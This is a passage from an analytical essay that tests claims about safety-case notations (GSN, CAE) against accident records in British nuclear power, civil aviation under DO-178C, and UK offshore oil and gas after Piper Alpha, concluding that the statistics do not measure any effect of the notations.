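Britain's record is too short to settle the matter. Its power reactors have run for roughly 1,600 reactor-years without an accident like those three. (The Windscale reactor that caught fire in 1957 made plutonium for weapons.) At the worldwide rate of three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, Britain would have had 0.24 accidents on average in that time, and the chance of having none would be about 79 per cent. It would probably have a clean record even if its regulation were no better than average.

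Much else changed as well. After Three Mile Island, American plants improved their control rooms and operator training. After Chernobyl, operators around the world set up an association to review each other's plants and share reports of incidents. Neither change involved CAE.

### Civil aviation

The aviation figure probably starts in 1959 because Boeing's widely used statistics on jet airliner accidents begin that year. Most of the fall in the fatal accident rate came before 1980, as airlines gained experience with jets and manufacturers improved them. The York researchers published their first accounts of GSN in the mid-1990s.

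GSN has had little to do with certifying airliners since then, either. A manufacturer first agrees with the certification authority, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, on which regulations apply to a new aircraft. It then proposes how it will show compliance. Under the main American rule for aircraft systems, as Rushby summarises it, the worse the consequences of a failure, the rarer it must be, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Catastrophic failures must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type.

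For software, the FAA accepts compliance with DO-178C, a set of guidelines written by committees of volunteers from the aviation industry and government. The first version came out in 1982, after certification work in the late 1970s showed that aircraft software had become complex enough for design errors to be a concern. The 1993 version sorted software into five levels by how serious the effects of a failure would be, with 66 objectives for the most critical level and 65, 57 and 28 for the next three. People independent of the developers had to carry out some of the checks. DO-178C, the 2011 version, raised the number of objectives for the most critical level to 71.

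DO-178C includes assurance cases as an option for unusual situations. Developers may use an alternative method if they explain why the system will still meet its safety objectives. In 2011 the committee added a sentence that calls an assurance case "one technique" for presenting this explanation. The sentence does not mention GSN or any other notation.

As in a safety case regime, an outside authority can refuse to approve an airliner. But the manufacturer shows that it has met objectives set by others, and does not have to construct its own argument for why the software is safe. GSN is used in other parts of aviation, including military aircraft and European air traffic management, but those uses also began in the 1990s or later.

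Even if DO-178C contains an unstated assurance case, that does not amount to using GSN. Rushby takes the idea of an implicit case seriously. The committee must have had reasons for choosing its objectives, and Holloway has been reconstructing the argument behind them. But nearly any sensible set of rules has some reasoning behind it, and if unstated reasoning counted as using GSN, the notation would also get credit for building codes and boiler inspections.

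Rushby considers existing practice in aviation undeniably effective, but writes that "we do not really know why". When he wrote in 2015, nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software, although some incidents came from faulty requirements, which DO-178C does not cover. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, later fitted this pattern. The flight control software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements let it push the nose down repeatedly based on a single faulty sensor.

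The most direct lesson for an AI company from this record is to have detailed common objectives and an authority that checks compliance. The record provides very little evidence about safety cases in either sense.

### Deaths offshore

The offshore row is different because a safety case regime covered the whole British industry for most of the period, but its starting year is a problem. Hansard (1991) gives the official count of deaths on or near British offshore installations as 173 in 1988, of which 167 were from Piper Alpha. In the previous nine years, the annual number ranged from 3 to 14. A fall measured from 1988 therefore mostly reflects the absence of a second Piper Alpha.

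The wiki's figure of 90 per cent still does not match the official counts. HSE (2022) reports four deaths in the ten years to 2021, so at most four people died in 2018, and the fall from 173 deaths in 1988 was about 98 per cent or more. Without Piper Alpha, the 1988 count is six, and no whole number of deaths is 90 per cent lower than that.

Averages over several years give a better comparison.

| Period | Deaths | Average per year |
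|---|---|---|
| 1979 to 1987 | 74 | 8.2 |
| April 1991 to March 2002 | 39 | 3.5 |
| April 2005 to March 2015 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 2012 to 2021 | 4 | 0.4 |

The second row comes from Hansard (2002) and the third from HSE figures reported by Oil and Gas Advancement. The last two periods overlap. The average fell by 95 per cent from the first row to the last, so although 1988 is a misleading starting point, British offshore work became much less deadly even with Piper Alpha left out. The size of the workforce does not explain the change, because HSE figures from 1995 imply about 28,000 offshore workers and there were the equivalent of 33,664 full-time workers in 2014/15.

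HSE's offshore statistics exclude air and sea transport, according to Mondaq's *Offshore health and safety statistics for 2008/09 published*. In April 2009 a helicopter bringing workers back from a platform crashed and killed 16 people, twice as many as the eight deaths HSE counted over ten years. The older figures give three deaths for 1986, although a helicopter carrying offshore workers crashed near Shetland that year and killed 45 people. But they do include a 1990 helicopter accident at the Brent Spar installation, which killed six. The table therefore understates the danger of working offshore, and its rows do not cover exactly the same kinds of accident.

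### A fall of 75 per cent within a decade

Rushby gives a different figure. He writes that reportable accidents in the offshore industry fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade of Britain adopting Cullen's recommendations, but he does not cite a source.

Hansard (1999) lists 87 deaths and major injuries in oil and gas extraction in Great Britain in 1992–93, the last full year before the safety case regulations came into force. An HSE release carried by Wired-Gov, *Offshore major and fatal injuries up in 2001/2*, lists three deaths and 55 major injuries offshore in 2001/02, 33 per cent fewer in total. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because the first includes onshore work and the rules for reporting injuries changed in 1996.

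Choosing the most favourable years doesn't produce 75 per cent either. The highest total in the 1999 table is 107, for 1990–91, and the lowest is 31, for 1996–97, a fall of 71 per cent. According to a footnote, later information put the lower figure at about 51, which would make the fall 52 per cent. Progress was also uneven. Offshore Technology reports 75 major injuries in 1998/9, the same number as in 1987–88 and 1989–90.

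Rushby may have meant a broader category that included injuries that kept someone off work for more than three days, which companies also had to report. There were 172 of these in 2001/02. Deaths and all reported injuries that year came to 230, so a fall of more than 75 per cent would require a starting figure above 920. That is possible, but the 1999 table does not count these less serious injuries.

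Rushby's figure is doubtful, but he avoids the wiki's mistake. He attributes the decline to the reforms after Piper Alpha and introduces structured arguments separately, in the next part of his history.

### What the offshore figures say about the regime

The strongest point in the regime's favour is when deaths fell. They averaged 8.5 a year from 1979 to 1982 and 8.0 from 1983 to 1987, so there was no clear improvement before Piper Alpha. They fell after the reforms and stayed low.

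Identifying which reform was responsible is much harder. Deaths and major injuries fell from 87 in 1992–93 to 59 in 1993–94 and 43 in 1994–95. This was the steepest fall in the series, and it came while HSE was still assessing most of the safety cases. Companies may have improved their installations in advance, as HSE believed, but other changes were under way at the same time. The figures were also volatile before the reforms. Serious accidents fell from 103 in 1985 to 59 in 1987, perhaps partly because companies cut back on work after oil prices collapsed in 1986.

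HSE concluded that it could not precisely separate the effects of the safety case regulations from those of other changes at the time. In its interim evaluation, it estimated that the industry had spent between £2.3 billion and £2.6 billion on safety changes after Piper Alpha by the end of 1995. The regulations accounted for about £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion of this. Some of the rest paid for emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, which the government had required in 1989. When researchers asked 21 companies what had shaped their safety management systems, nine said the regulations had directly influenced them, and ten of the other 12 named the Cullen Report as the main influence. The industry also had a new regulator from 1991 and new rules on fires, explosions and wells in the mid-1990s, and companies were automating platforms and reducing the number of people on board.

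The same evaluation contains two large percentages that readers might mistake for results. One comes from HSE's economists, who forecast before the regulations that better equipment would cut the risk of a major disaster by 90 per cent within three years. Nothing shows that the wiki's 90 per cent comes from this forecast.

The other figure is a 70 per cent reduction in the risk of death, which HSE calculated from the safety cases of 13 installations. The operators had estimated the risk before and after planned improvements, and HSE converted these estimates into expected deaths, which fell from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction. HSE called this a predicted potential reduction and said that causes other than the regulations probably contributed.

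The official death counts offer a rough check on those estimates. The 13 installations had about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce, so if they were typical, four expected deaths a year would mean about 50 a year across the industry. The actual average from 1979 to 1990 was 22, even with Piper Alpha included. The 13 installations may have been more dangerous than most, or the operators' calculations may have overstated the risk. Either way, the 70 per cent figure compares two sets of calculations, and actual deaths may have changed by a different amount.

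Injury statistics are also a poor guide to the accidents the regulations were meant to prevent. Slips and falls cause many injuries but cannot destroy a platform. No disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since 1988, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than it seems. There was one in the 21 years between the first offshore gas production in 1967 and 1988. If that was the true long-run rate, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of seeing none in the 33 years since 1993, even without any improvement.

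Oil and gas leaks are more useful to study, because they can lead to major fires and happen often enough to count. There were 4,294 in British waters from 1992 to 2012. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, analysed the releases from 1995 to 2011, allowing for each installation's type, age, location and water depth. They called existing evidence that the industry's record had improved "scanty". In their basic model, releases per installation fell by 3.2 per cent a year, or about 41 per cent over the period. Major releases fell further, from an average of 19 a year to 3.6.

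Acheampong and colleagues attribute this to the commitment of companies and the regulator under the safety case regime. Their results support a more cautious reading. The data begin after the regime did, so there is no earlier period to compare. When they added the oil price to the model, the downward trend was no longer statistically significant. Their yearly estimates show little change from 1995 to 2004, and releases were clearly lower only from about 2006. (The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which is out of line with the other years and probably an error.) A regime that began in 1993 could still have taken more than a decade to take full effect. But the later improvement also coincides with a large HSE inspection programme on the condition of ageing platforms, which reported in 2007.

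That inspection programme is a reason to value the regulator, even if it complicates the argument for the safety case itself. Inspectors visiting the platforms found that operators with accepted safety cases had let important equipment deteriorate. An HSE official quoted by Offshore Technology called the agency's report a "wake-up call" about major hazards, after a period in which the industry seemed to have concentrated on personal injuries.

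### No offshore figure for a notation

None of these statistics measures GSN or CAE. British offshore law has never required either, and the University of York dates the industry's use of GSN to 2008 onwards, by which time most of the fall in deaths had happened. In 2018, the last year in the wiki's figure, Thompson and Taylor were still proposing GSN-based software that "could" make safety cases more useful, and suggested replacing the existing documents with interactive ones.

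If enough operators had switched to a notation at different times, a researcher might still find an effect by comparing leaks on their platforms before and after the switch, with platforms that kept prose safety cases as a control. The official tables sort accidents by year and severity, and Acheampong and colleagues sorted leaks by the age, type, depth and location of the installation, but neither recorded how the operator had written its safety case.
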